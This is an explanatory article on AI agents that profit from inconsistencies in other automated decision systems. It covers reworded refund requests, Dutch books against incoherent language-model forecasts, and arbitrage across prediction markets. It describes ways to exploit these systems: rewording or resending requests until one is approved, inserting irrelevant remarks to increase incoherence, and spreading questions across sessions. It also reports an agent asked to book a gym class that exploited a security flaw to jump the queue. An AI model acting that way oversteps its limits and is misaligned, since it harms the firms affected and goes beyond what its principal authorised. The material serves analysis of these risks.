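# AI agents that exploit inconsistencies between other AI systems' decisions

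## What it means for one AI system to profit from another's inconsistency

Software now makes many commercial decisions that clerks or dealers used to make. It sets prices, values used goods, underwrites insurance, approves refunds and responds to offers, often without anyone reviewing the individual case. The people and firms dealing with these systems have started to use their own software to search, compare, haggle and buy. If a system's decisions are inconsistent with each other, the customer's software can sometimes profit from the inconsistency.

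In a hypothetical example, a shop's pricing system sells a camera lens for 80, while another firm's automated buy-back system offers 95 for the same lens in the same condition. An AI agent that checks both prices can buy at 80 and sell at 95. If postage and payment fees come to 5, it earns 10 on each lens. The firms may not notice anything wrong, because each has traded at a price its own system produced. The trade also does not show which system made the mistake. If such lenses resell for 110, the shop charged too little and the buy-back firm still makes money. If they resell for 85, the buy-back firm loses 10 on each one.

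The shop's software and the buy-back software are both *decision systems*, meaning software that sets a price, approves or refuses a request, or makes an offer without a person deciding each case. The simplest design in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) is a single language model that reads an insurance application alongside a fixed guidebook and decides whether the insurer should take the risk, with no outside lookup and no explicit check for missing information. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions over several steps towards a goal, such as buying, claiming or negotiating. Economists call the person or firm whose goal it pursues its *principal*. One program can be both a decision system and an agent, as when a shop's negotiating bot decides on customers' offers and pursues the shop's profit margin.

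An *inconsistency* is a difference between decisions that no relevant difference between the cases justifies, so a higher price for delivery to a remote island doesn't count. *Arbitrage* means combining transactions at inconsistent prices to guarantee a profit. Many writers use the word more loosely. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), for example, applies it to any exploiting of price discrepancies between markets or securities, which includes bets that can lose. In the strict sense, the lens trade is arbitrage only if the agent has a firm offer of 95 before it pays the 80. *Exploitation* is broader and means gaining at a decision system's expense from its errors, contradictions or predictable reactions, whether or not the profit is guaranteed.

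### Where the inconsistencies come from

An AI system can decide the same case differently when it is reworded. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) took complaints from the US consumer finance regulator's public database and had two language models rewrite each one in 36 styles, suggesting writers of different ages, regions, education levels and incomes. The models were told to keep every fact. Three decision systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. On 1,000 held-out complaints, two versions of the same complaint got different answers about money 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time, depending on the system. An agent can try more than two versions, and across all 36 styles the systems gave conflicting answers about money for between 10 and 23 percent of complaints.

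Facts still counted for at least 49 times as much as style in every system. Some of the rewrites also changed a fact despite instructions not to. One auditing model flagged a material change in 3.3 percent of the rewrites, and another flagged one in 11.7 percent. When Priest excluded the flagged rewrites, most of the disagreement remained.

A system can also contradict itself when it gets the same case twice. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a paraphrase of Airbnb's refund policy and a request from a guest whose hot water ran out after ten minutes. The policy covers an advertised amenity that does not work and excludes minor inconveniences. The model approved the refund in three of six identical tries. The researchers had deliberately selected such close calls. From 310 candidate requests, they kept the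 65 that the model approved in one to three of four tries. Over 34 further tries, the model approved 24 of those 65 between a quarter and three quarters of the time.

AI systems decide ordinary cases more consistently than close calls. When Priest gave the small model GPT-4o-mini identical complaints again at a later date, it repeated its earlier decision 97.2 percent of the time. But a persistent agent has good reason to seek out close calls. If each request has an even chance of approval, three tries give the agent a seven-in-eight chance of at least one approval, provided that the firm accepts repeat requests and its system judges each one independently.

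Better models are still inconsistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, running each five times on every task in a set that included simulated airline customer service with refunds and rebookings. It scored consistency as the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the model succeeds at a task. A model that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time would score 0. Consistency was only modest even among models released up to mid-2026, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Outcomes still varied when the researchers set random variation to zero in the models that allowed it, which they attributed to factors such as arithmetic rounding and server load.

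Different firms' systems can disagree about a case, as with the lens, even when each is consistent on its own. In *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, Xie (2026) models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that estimate an item's value from different information, and shows that they can fail to trade even when both follow the same rule for sharing the gain. A disagreement between firms' systems is therefore weak evidence that either system is faulty. Neither firm can find the disagreement by testing its own software, since it exists only between the two systems.

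The remaining source is a set of related cases whose answers cannot all be right. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked language models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. In one particularly bad instance, a model gave 0.4000 for one range, 0.3833 for the range next to it, and 0.8167 for the two together, although the parts add up to 0.7833. Someone who could bet at those odds would make a Dutch book by backing the two parts and betting against the whole, which would yield a profit whatever the stock did. Nobody could trade on these answers, and the profit serves only as a measure of the inconsistency. Repeating the questions would not have exposed the problem, because the model studied most closely gave the same answer in all five passes 95 percent of the time.

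An agent can also exploit a system whose decisions are consistent. Suppose the shop's system always charges 1 less than its cheapest rival, down to a floor of 60. Every price follows the same rule, but an outside agent that works out this *reaction rule* can still profit. It can wait for a rival's sale, or post a low price of its own to bring the shop's price down before it buys. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "policy exploitation" for cases where an agent identifies a flaw in its counterpart and builds a strategy around it, and describes this as most viable where one agent is more capable or better informed than the other.

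### When a gap is worth money

Most inconsistencies yield no profit. An agent profits only if the gap exceeds the cost of finding and using it, the decision binds the firm that made it, and the agent can repeat the trade often enough before the gap closes. If the gap is g, the cost of each transaction is c, the search cost is s and the number of repetitions is n, the profit is n × (g − c) − s. In the lens example, g is 15 and c is 5.

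Costs often determine whether one AI system can profit from another's inconsistency. *When AI Agents Meet MEV* (2026), which examines trading between separate blockchains, criticizes earlier models for leaving out transaction costs that often make such arbitrage infeasible.

Whether an offer binds matters just as much. In June 2026 a BMW dealer's AI chatbot offered to buy back a customer's car, and the dealer withdrew the offer as too good, as Hughes (2026) recounts in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer*. An agent with the lens runs the same risk. Say that it has already paid 80, and that it can get only 60 elsewhere if the buy-back firm backs out. With costs of 5 either way, it breaks even only if the firm honours about 71 percent of its offers. (When a firm may lawfully back out is a separate question.)

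The games retailer GameStop provided a real case like that of the lens, with both prices set by one company. In January 2026 it sold a new Nintendo Switch 2 for $414.99 and gave $472.50 in credit for the same console, because a 25 percent trade-in bonus applied when the customer added any pre-owned game, even a 99-cent one. According to Tom's Hardware's *GameStop patches 'infinite money glitch' for Nintendo Switch 2 trade-in* (2026), a YouTuber went from store to store for two days and ended up with $150 in store credit, a console and several games. GameStop closed the loophole within days of the YouTuber's video. Each round gained about $56 in credit that only GameStop would accept, and the YouTuber had to carry the consoles from store to store.

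Cheap agents change the calculation mainly by lowering s, the search cost. Suppose one item in a hundred has a gap like the lens's. A person who needs ten minutes for each comparison and values an hour at 20 spends about 333 to find one, and then has to sell 34 lenses to come out ahead. An agent that makes each comparison for 0.02 spends 2, which it recovers with its first sale. If a gap will last for only one sale, the smallest gap worth looking for falls from 338 to 7, with both figures including 5 for postage and fees. The proportional drop is even larger when nothing has to be shipped, as with quotes, refunds and claims.

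Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) make the general argument in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents lower the threshold of what is "worth doing", collect many quotes in parallel and keep going after repeated failures. Agents are also easy to copy, so developers can spread the cost of training one over millions of instances, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Agents already make very small payments. *When AI Agents Meet MEV* counts more than 140 million blockchain payments by autonomous agents by early 2026, worth $43 million in total, or about 31 cents each on average.

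Gaps of that size are common in shops. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes a test in which 437 shoppers in four US cities put the same groceries from the same store into their carts on the delivery service Instacart at the same moment. Almost three quarters of the items showed more than one price. 6abc's *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments* (2025) gives the example of a box of crackers in Seattle that cost some shoppers $3.99 and others $4.89. Few people would spend ten minutes to save 90 cents, but an agent might, if it had any way to get the lower price. This opportunity was also brief. The Associated Press's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that Instacart announced the end of the programme later the same month.

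Cheap agents also weaken the protection that firms get from tedium, because a dull task such as a phone call does not deter an agent. Firms seldom list tedium as a protection, but economists use the term "sludge" for frictions that benefit a firm at its customers' expense. *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?* (Page, 2026) gives the example of a newspaper subscription that a reader could take out online but could cancel only by telephone.

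Price gaps may still persist. Shahidi and colleagues recall that they survived the internet, contrary to many economists' expectations, partly because sellers found ways to make their offers hard to compare. They think similar forces may affect shopping by agents, and they note that some websites can already charge automated visitors for access, which would raise s again.

### Shopping, bargaining, arbitrage, manipulation and fraud

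Much of what agents do with other systems' prices is ordinary commerce. An agent that finds the lens at 80 when other shops charge 90, and buys it for somebody who needs one, is *comparison shopping*. If it offers 70 and waits without revealing that its owner would pay 90, it is *bargaining hard*. Buyers have long kept quiet in this way; Shahidi and colleagues cite Disney, which bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that sellers would not raise their prices. An agent that buys the lens and resells it for 95 is engaging in *arbitrage*. In all three cases, the agent accepts the other side's decisions as they are or openly asks for better ones.

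An agent's conduct becomes *manipulation* when it alters the information a decision system receives in order to change the decision. For example, it might post sham listings for the lens at 120 so that the buy-back system raises its offer. In financial markets, such conduct includes spoofing (placing orders that the trader intends to cancel) and wash trading (trading with oneself to feign demand). *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) distinguishes arbitrageurs from manipulators and studies both in simulation, because public trading data don't label who was doing what. *Fraud*, in the everyday sense, is lying about the case itself, such as by sending in a scratched lens as new or claiming a refund for a parcel that arrived intact.

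Bargaining becomes deception when an agent goes from withholding information to making a false statement, such as claiming to have a rival offer that does not exist. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* classes both false claims of that kind and the exploitation of a counterpart's flaw as "deceptive bargaining strategies". That category seems too broad, because an agent can base its whole strategy on a flaw without saying anything untrue.

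The hot-water refund is a borderline case. Suppose the system refuses the guest's request, and the guest's agent keeps rewording and resending it until the system approves it. Every statement in every version is true, but the agent has gained from noise in the system's decisions rather than from the merits of the claim. As long as the firm allows repeat requests and can see the earlier refusals, this looks like hard bargaining. If the agent opens a second account to hide the refusals, it is deceiving the firm. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether markets should let one person act through several personas.

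### People, algorithms and autonomous agents

In stories about "AI exploiting AI", the exploiter is often a person. The GameStop trader was a man who used no AI. The BMW customer in Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026) believed he was dealing with a salesman. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists talked an AI agent running a shop in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. These cases show that automated systems make expensive mistakes, but not that an AI agent would have found those mistakes unaided. The same is true when a person uses an AI tool to draft a claim, since the person still picks the target.

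Pricing and trading algorithms have a longer record than general-purpose agents, but most follow a narrow rule or a learned strategy in one market. Evidence about them is useful for understanding speed and predictable reactions, but it is little help in judging whether a general-purpose agent would notice a stray trade-in bonus.

The evidence is thinnest for autonomous language-model agents. Priest, Yao and colleagues, and Andrews and Sarkar all measured how language models decide and found openings for exploitation, but no agent in their experiments tried to profit from them. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare and that developers tested their systems in isolation. Live incidents have appeared since. TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (August 2026) described an agent in Australia that found no free place,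 exploited a security flaw in the booking system and jumped the queue. No person chose that target, so the case is stronger evidence of initiative than any of the shop stories. But the agent exploited a flaw in the software's security, which a booking system with perfectly consistent decisions could also have had.

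## Measuring inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

Priest counted the complaints that got conflicting answers, and Rabanser and colleagues scored how reliably a model repeated its successes. These figures measure how often a system disagrees with itself, but not how much someone dealing with the system could gain from the disagreement. For systems that state probabilities, that amount has an exact definition, based on a theorem that Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician and actuary, published in 1937.

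Many automated prices depend on probabilities, such as the chance of a claim for an insurance premium or the chance of default for a loan's interest rate. Probabilities must satisfy strict rules, so an outsider can show that a set of them is inconsistent without knowing which one is wrong.

### Probabilities as prices

De Finetti treated a probability as the fair price of a contract that pays 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A system that gives the event a probability of 0.50 should be equally willing to buy or sell the contract at 0.50. The bettor then chooses which side to take and how many contracts to trade.

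Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the probability that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and got 50 percent. In a separate chat, they asked for the probability that someone who is not a Democrat would win and got 55 percent. A bettor who could sell the model a contract paying 1 on each outcome, at prices equal to those probabilities, would collect 1.05 and pay out exactly 1, whoever won. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and here it guarantees a profit of 0.05.

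De Finetti proved that such a book exists exactly when the stated probabilities are incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution fits them all. If one distribution does fit, every bet at the stated prices has an average profit of zero under it. Any combination of these bets therefore also averages zero, so it cannot make a profit in every outcome.

If no probability distribution fits the answers, some combination of bets must win in every outcome. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that, as a result, once a set of answers has passed a search over all possible bets, no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent. The search also doesn't require knowing what eventually happens, so it works for events that are still years away.

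### The largest guaranteed profit

Anyone who doubles every bet in a Dutch book doubles the profit, so the profit means little until the total stake is fixed. Andrews and Sarkar set the total at 1 and look for the bets with the best worst case:

L(p) = max over b, with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1, of { min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) }

Here i indexes the events the system has priced, and pᵢ is the probability it stated for event i. Similarly, j indexes the possible outcomes, divided finely enough that each one determines whether each event happens. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The bettor chooses bᵢ, the number of contracts to buy on event i, and a negative bᵢ means selling contracts.

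The term bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) is therefore what the bet on event i earns in outcome j, and the sum is what all the bets earn. Taking the minimum over outcomes gives the bettor's worst result, and taking the maximum over bets makes that worst result as good as possible. A stake here is the amount a contract could pay out, not the cash exchanged at the start, so someone who buys half a contract at 0.10 has staked 0.5 and paid 0.05. The calculation is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly when the list of outcomes is short.

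The previous section's stock forecasts, which gave two adjoining ranges less in total than their union, show the formula at work. The best bets buy a third of a contract on each part and sell a third of a contract on the union:

| Bet | Cash at the start | Paid if the return is in the first range | Paid if it is in the second range | Paid if it is in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1/3 of the first range at 0.4000 | −0.1333 | +0.3333 | 0 | 0 |
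| Buy 1/3 of the second range at 0.3833 | −0.1278 | 0 | +0.3333 | 0 |
| Sell 1/3 of the union at 0.8167 | +0.2722 | −0.3333 | −0.3333 | 0 |
| Total | +0.0111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The later payments cancel in every column, so the bettor keeps the 0.0111 received at the start. The gap between the union and its parts is 0.0334, and capturing it takes three contracts, so the profit per unit staked is a third of the gap.

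The same number measures how far the forecasts are from being consistent. Raising each part by 0.0111 and lowering the union by the same amount gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which are consistent apart from rounding. Any repair must change at least one forecast by at least 0.0111, because three changes have to close a gap of 0.0334.

L(p) always equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, where the distance between two sets of forecasts is the largest difference on any one event. Suppose that some coherent set lies within a distance d of the stated forecasts. If the coherent forecasts were correct, each contract would be mispriced by at most d, so a bettor with a total stake of 1 would earn at most d on average. The guaranteed profit is the profit in the worst outcome, which cannot be better than the average, so it cannot exceed d either. Andrews and Sarkar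 use the minimax theorem from game theory to prove that the bettor can always find bets that guarantee a profit equal to the distance to the nearest coherent set.

The figure has a third, practical reading. If the bettor pays a fee f for each whole contract, a total stake of 1 costs f in fees. L(p) is then the highest fee at which the Dutch book still breaks even. A charge of just over 1.1 cents on each contract worth a dollar would wipe out the profit in the table. (Dealers who buy slightly below their stated price and sell slightly above it get the same protection.)

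### How incoherent language models are

Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers from 15 language models, including several of the leading models of mid-2026. The questions covered 100 stock-days, each one stock on one trading date between August and December 2025. For each stock-day, the researchers gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not the company's name. They divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that those ranges can form, such as "in the lowest range" or "not in the lowest range". They asked each question in a fresh session with no memory of the others, as if each came from a different customer.

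The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with a mean guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.1994, almost a hundred times as much. Rounding could not explain even the lowest figure, because the models gave four decimal places, which limits the profit from rounding to 0.00005.

Accuracy varied far less than consistency. The study measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. The 15 models scored between 0.1966 and 0.2157. Models that differ greatly in how much they contradict themselves can therefore look similar when judged by accuracy. Ranking the models by accuracy still gave largely the same order as ranking them by consistency, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However,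 some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would make them look more accurate than they are.

Questions that link several events produced more incoherence. When the researchers added questions about two stocks jointly, such as whether both would fall in given ranges, the mean profit for GPT-OSS-120B rose by 0.0024. Part of such a rise is automatic, because adding events to a set cannot lower the largest guaranteed profit. The researchers therefore compared sets with the same number of questions but tighter or looser logical links. The tightly linked sets still gave more profit, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

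Extra information did not reliably make the answers more coherent. A table of how often past returns had fallen in each range helped, but the company's name made the answers less coherent, and adding a recent news headline about the company made them much less coherent. Instructions for a sensible forecasting procedure also greatly reduced coherence.

The researchers also added short, seemingly irrelevant notes from the supposed customer, such as that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70 percent. Most of the seven notes increased incoherence significantly, and the worst increased it about tenfold. The two with the largest effects were a statement of optimism about the stock and an admission that the customer knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%". The second may have pulled every answer towards 70 percent, including the answers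 for an event and its opposite, which would then add up to more than 100 percent. If so, a bettor could deliberately add such a remark to increase the incoherence.

The models did much better when they could see the related questions together. GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when all 14 questions came in a single query. Filbry and colleagues found a similar pattern with real forecasting questions about politics, markets and technology. They ran 30 small tests on each of three models, checking whether the answers respected rewording, negation and rising thresholds. When each question was asked in a separate chat, more than half of the tests failed for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, failures fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single test for Google's smaller Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues counted any contradiction, however small,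 so their failure rates don't measure how much a bettor could win. Commercial systems usually deal with each customer in a separate session, so a bettor would have good reason to spread related questions over several sessions.

Nobody could trade on any of these forecasts, because no firm backed them with money. Andrews and Sarkar also studied only one kind of forecast. They ran most of their experiments with wording only on GPT-OSS-120B, which they chose partly because it had seemed unusually coherent in early trials.

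### An earlier measure based on a market that adjusts

The formula above assumes that the system's price is fixed however much the bettor trades. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) instead uses a market maker whose price moves with each trade, as on some prediction markets. The bettor earns less from each trade as the price approaches a coherent value, so the profit is limited even without a cap on the stake.

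The two measures rank errors differently. Suppose one system gives an event 0.50 and its opposite 0.60, while another gives 0.89 and 0.01. Both totals differ from 1 by 0.10, so the fixed-price formula yields 0.05 in either case. With the adjusting market maker, the guaranteed profit is about 0.010 in the first case and 0.057 in the second. The second profit is larger because it depends on the odds, and near a probability of 0 or 1, as with the 0.01 here, a small change in probability is a large change in the odds.

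Paleka and colleagues tested ten rules, including negation, paraphrase and several rules for conditional probabilities. They counted a violation when the contradiction was at least as bad as assigning probabilities of 0.50 to an event and 0.60 to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke the negation rule in 58 percent of cases drawn from prediction-market questions and the paraphrase rule in 56 percent. It did better on the rule that an event can't be more likely than something it implies, which it broke in 27 percent of cases.

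They also asked whether coherence could be used to estimate accuracy before the outcome is known. How well this worked depended heavily on the rule. Across the models, violations of the basic rule for conditional probabilities correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on the prediction-market questions and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so the models that violated it more on the news questions tended, if anything, to be more accurate.

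### The same question in different words

The simplest coherence requirement is the *law of one price*, under which the same thing must get the same price however and wherever someone asks for it. In one test by Filbry and colleagues, Gemini gave a 3 percent chance that direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027. It gave a 10 percent chance that the death toll would "reach four figures". Buying a contract on the first wording at 0.03 and selling one on the second at 0.10 would guarantee a profit of 0.07 per pair of contracts, or 0.035 per unit staked.

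The two wordings must mean the same thing, which is easy to get wrong. In another of their pairs, one question is whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots, and the other is whether courts will "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so different answers to the two questions don't necessarily contradict each other.

There is reason to expect language models to break the law of one price. In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) point out that a language model assigns probabilities to strings of words, whereas the laws of probability apply to what the words mean. The probabilities of all the strings the model might write next add up to 1. If any other string has a nonzero probability, the probabilities of a sentence and its negation must add up to less than 1, even though one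 of the two has to be true. By a similar argument, some pairs of sentences with the same meaning must get different probabilities. But these are probabilities that a model will write a given sentence, whereas a forecast is a number that the model writes when asked for one. The argument therefore shows that nothing in the basic design enforces coherence, but not that a model's stated forecasts must be incoherent.

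Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, finds a problem in the training goal instead. Language models first learn by predicting text, and ideal training would produce a perfect imitator of the people who wrote that text. Dragonevskiy proves that if those people disagree with each other and also write differently, the imitator will quote different prices in different styles.

Suppose two authors wrote equal amounts of the training text. The first always asserts some claim and writes formally 60 percent of the time. The second always denies it and writes formally 40 percent of the time. Formal text has a 60 percent chance of coming from the first author, so the imitator gives the claim a probability of 0.60 when the question is formal. When the question is informal, it gives 0.40. It gives the denial 0.40 in the formal style and 0.60 in the informal one, so its answers are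 coherent within each style because the two probabilities sum to 1.

A bettor can buy one contract at the informal price of 0.40 and sell one at the formal price of 0.60. The two contracts cancel whether or not the claim is true, and the bettor keeps 0.20. Dragonevskiy's theorem states the profit this way, per pair of contracts. Andrews and Sarkar use profit per unit staked, which is 0.10 here because the pair uses a stake of 2. More training text or a larger model would not narrow the gap, because the imitator in the example is already perfect.

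In the training text, style is evidence about the author, and therefore about what the author will say. A reasoner who ignored it would predict the text less well, so one could object that the imitator has made no mistake. Dragonevskiy accepts that style is evidence in the training text, but replies that this evidence disappears once the system is in use. A customer can phrase a question formally or informally at will, and the choice has no bearing on whether the claim is true. The bettor collects the 0.20 even if there were good reasons for both prices.

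The reply is convincing where the person asking chooses the wording freely and the firm intends the wordings to be equivalent. It is weaker where wording carries information about the case, as when a seller's precise description of a used camera suggests that the seller has looked after it. That information is lost if sellers have agents write in whatever style gets the best price. Andrews adds that if a model is instructed to play different roles, it isn't clear that its probabilities should agree across them. A firm has to decide which of its system's answers address the same question before it can test them for consistency.

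Dragonevskiy also measured the effect in small open-weight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using several question formats, including yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. The main test, fixed in advance, found little incoherence within a single format. But a later analysis found that bets across those two formats had a mean guaranteed profit per unit staked of 0.151 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested, 0.021 for the middle one and 0.064 for the largest. The largest was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, and its contradictions were mostly in comparisons of mountains and rivers, where it was less confident.

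That pattern fits the theorem, although Dragonevskiy notes that matching a result to a theorem afterwards does not test it. The theorem describes pure imitators, whereas commercial models are trained further, which could narrow or widen the gap. Dragonevskiy has tried training models against a simulated bettor, with some success. The results from much larger models in separate chats at least show that models still contradict themselves when the wording changes.

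### Forecasts that change in a predictable way

A system's forecasts can be coherent at every moment and still be inconsistent over time. Suppose a system gives a used car a 0.60 chance of selling for more than 10,000 at auction. An inspection report is due tomorrow, and the system considers a good report and a bad one equally likely. It would raise its forecast to 0.70 after a good report and lower it to 0.40 after a bad one. These two forecasts average 0.55, so today's 0.60 is too high by the system's own estimates.

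Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, work out how much a bettor could take from such a system. They write D for the total variation distance between the current prediction and the average prediction the system expects to make after the update. This is the largest difference between the two predictions in the probability of any event. For a yes-or-no question like the car's, D is the gap between the two probabilities, here 0.05.

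The bettor needs three trades:

1. Today, sell the system a contract that pays 1 if the car fetches more than 10,000. The price is 0.60.
2. Also today, buy from the system a contract that will pay whatever price it puts on the first contract tomorrow. The fair price for this is 0.55.
3. Tomorrow, after the report, buy the first contract back at the new price, using the payment from the second contract.

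The bettor receives 0.60 and pays 0.55 today. Tomorrow's payment and purchase cancel out, whatever is in the report, and so do the two positions on the auction. The profit is 0.05 times the size of the trades.

That size has a limit, because the system must have enough money to pay what it might owe. Suppose it starts with 1 and the bettor trades α contracts of each kind. The system loses 0.05α today and must be able to pay out α later, so 1 − 0.05α must be at least α. The largest possible α is therefore 1/1.05, which gives the bettor a profit of 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8 percent of the system's money. In general, the largest sure loss is D/(1 + D), and Reason and colleagues prove that no other set of trades can cause a larger one under the same limit. This figure is a share of the system's wealth, so it isn't directly comparable with a profit per unit staked.

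The second trade is harder to arrange, because few shops or insurers would sell a contract on what their own software will quote tomorrow. Without that contract, the bettor can still sell at 0.60 today and buy back tomorrow, which loses 0.10 after a good report and gains 0.20 after a bad one. If the two reports really are equally likely, the average gain is 0.05, but it is no longer guaranteed, so it counts here as exploitation rather than arbitrage.

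D would be zero if a model updated perfectly by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, but most practical models only approximate it. Reason and colleagues tested several such approximations on the problem of choosing which data to collect next. Selection methods that would agree for a coherent model picked different data on a substantial share of decisions. How much these disagreements hurt performance depended mainly on the model's accuracy. Incoherence was a reason to examine a model more closely, but did not by itself show that its decisions hurt performance much.

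### What a coherent system can still lose

A system can be badly wrong even if there is no Dutch book against it. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. Its probabilities are all 0 or 1 and are consistent with each other. Similarly, if a system gives 0.90 to an event that happens half the time and 0.10 to its opposite, L(p) is zero, but a bettor who knows the true frequency can sell the contract at 0.90 and earn 0.40 on average. That is nearly 200 times the mean guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B. The bettor might lose on any single contract, but the gains should outweigh the losses if an agent can repeat the bet many times.

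Low incoherence can therefore be a misleading sign of quality. In Dragonevskiy's experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model passed most of the tests within a single format, but it was almost certain of nearly all its answers, which suggests overconfidence more than careful reasoning. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question will also pass the negation and paraphrase checks.

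Making the forecasts in the stock example agree lowers their total squared error whatever the stock does, but it can make individual forecasts worse. If the return falls in neither range, the forecasts for both ranges get worse, and the forecast for their union improves by enough to outweigh this. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to related questions to make them more consistent. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules, and they were not reliably more accurate.

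Checking for every possible contradiction is also hard. Thirty yes-or-no claims can have more than a billion combinations of true and false, and each further claim can double the number. Dragonevskiy uses earlier computer science results to show that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Andrews and Sarkar kept their problem small by using only four ranges, which gives 4 outcomes for one day and 256 for four days.

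A firm can quickly check for every contradiction between two or three claims, and many of those found so far are that small. A system that passes these checks may still contradict itself across ten claims, even if every smaller group of them is consistent. An outside agent would also have trouble finding such a contradiction, but it needs only one, while the firm has to rule out all of them.

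## Buying from one automated price and selling to another

Probabilities on a prediction market are prices at which people trade, unlike those in Andrews and Sarkar's experiments. A "yes" contract pays 1 if an event happens, a "no" contract pays 1 if it doesn't, and traders can buy and sell both until the result is known. The dominant markets are Kalshi, a US exchange, and Polymarket, which records its trades on a public blockchain. Trading volume on the two doubled between May and July 2026, mostly because of sports (Radde 2026, *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*).

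A price on these venues is the best offer that any trader, human or program, has left in the order book, the list of unfilled offers to buy and sell. Because that price doesn't usually come from one decision system, a prediction market is an imperfect stand-in for a shop or an insurer. However, its records let researchers measure the price gaps and what traders earned from them, which they can rarely do with private firms' quotes.

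### The trade step by step

If "yes" costs 0.46 on one venue and "no" on the same event costs 0.50 on another, an agent can buy one of each for 0.96 and receive 1 whatever the outcome. Buying "no" at 0.50 is equivalent to selling "yes" at 0.50, so the agent has in effect bought "yes" at 0.46 and sold it at 0.50.

The agent first has to observe both prices. It needs the prices at which it can buy immediately and the number of contracts on offer, because the price of the last trade may no longer be available.

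The agent then has to check that the contracts are identical. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives the example of bets on New York's highest temperature. Kalshi used the weather station in Central Park, and Polymarket used the one at LaGuardia Airport. If the temperature passes the threshold only at LaGuardia, an agent with "yes" on Kalshi and "no" on Polymarket loses both bets.

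Sometimes only one direction of the trade is safe. In the 2024 US presidential election, Polymarket paid out on the candidate the media declared the winner, and Kalshi on the candidate who was inaugurated. An agent with "yes" on Trump at Polymarket and "no" at Kalshi would have lost both bets only if he had taken office after the media called the race for his opponent. With "no" at Polymarket and "yes" at Kalshi, it would have lost both if the media had called the race for him and he had never taken office.

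Fees reduce the profit on each pair to 1 − p₁ − p₂ − f₁ − f₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and f₁ and f₂ are the costs of trading on each venue. Fees of 0.01 on each side cut the 0.04 profit to 0.02, and fees of 0.02 on each side leave nothing. The venues also hold the agent's money until the event is settled. A profit of 0.02 on an outlay of 0.98 is a return of about 2 percent, which is excellent if settlement takes a week but poor if it takes a year.

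Finally, the agent has to execute both sides, and it can't do so at exactly the same instant on two separate venues. Say that it wants 1,000 pairs and gets all the "yes" contracts, but finds only 600 "no" contracts at 0.50 before the price rises to 0.55. With fees of 0.01 per contract, the outcome depends on what happens with the remaining 400:

| The other 400 "yes" contracts | Profit on the 600 pairs | Profit on the 400 | Total |
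|---|---|---|---|
| More "no" contracts appear at 0.50 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| The agent buys "no" at 0.55 | 12 | −12 | 0 |
| The agent keeps them and the event happens | 12 | 212 | 224 |
| The agent keeps them and it doesn't happen | 12 | −188 | −176 |

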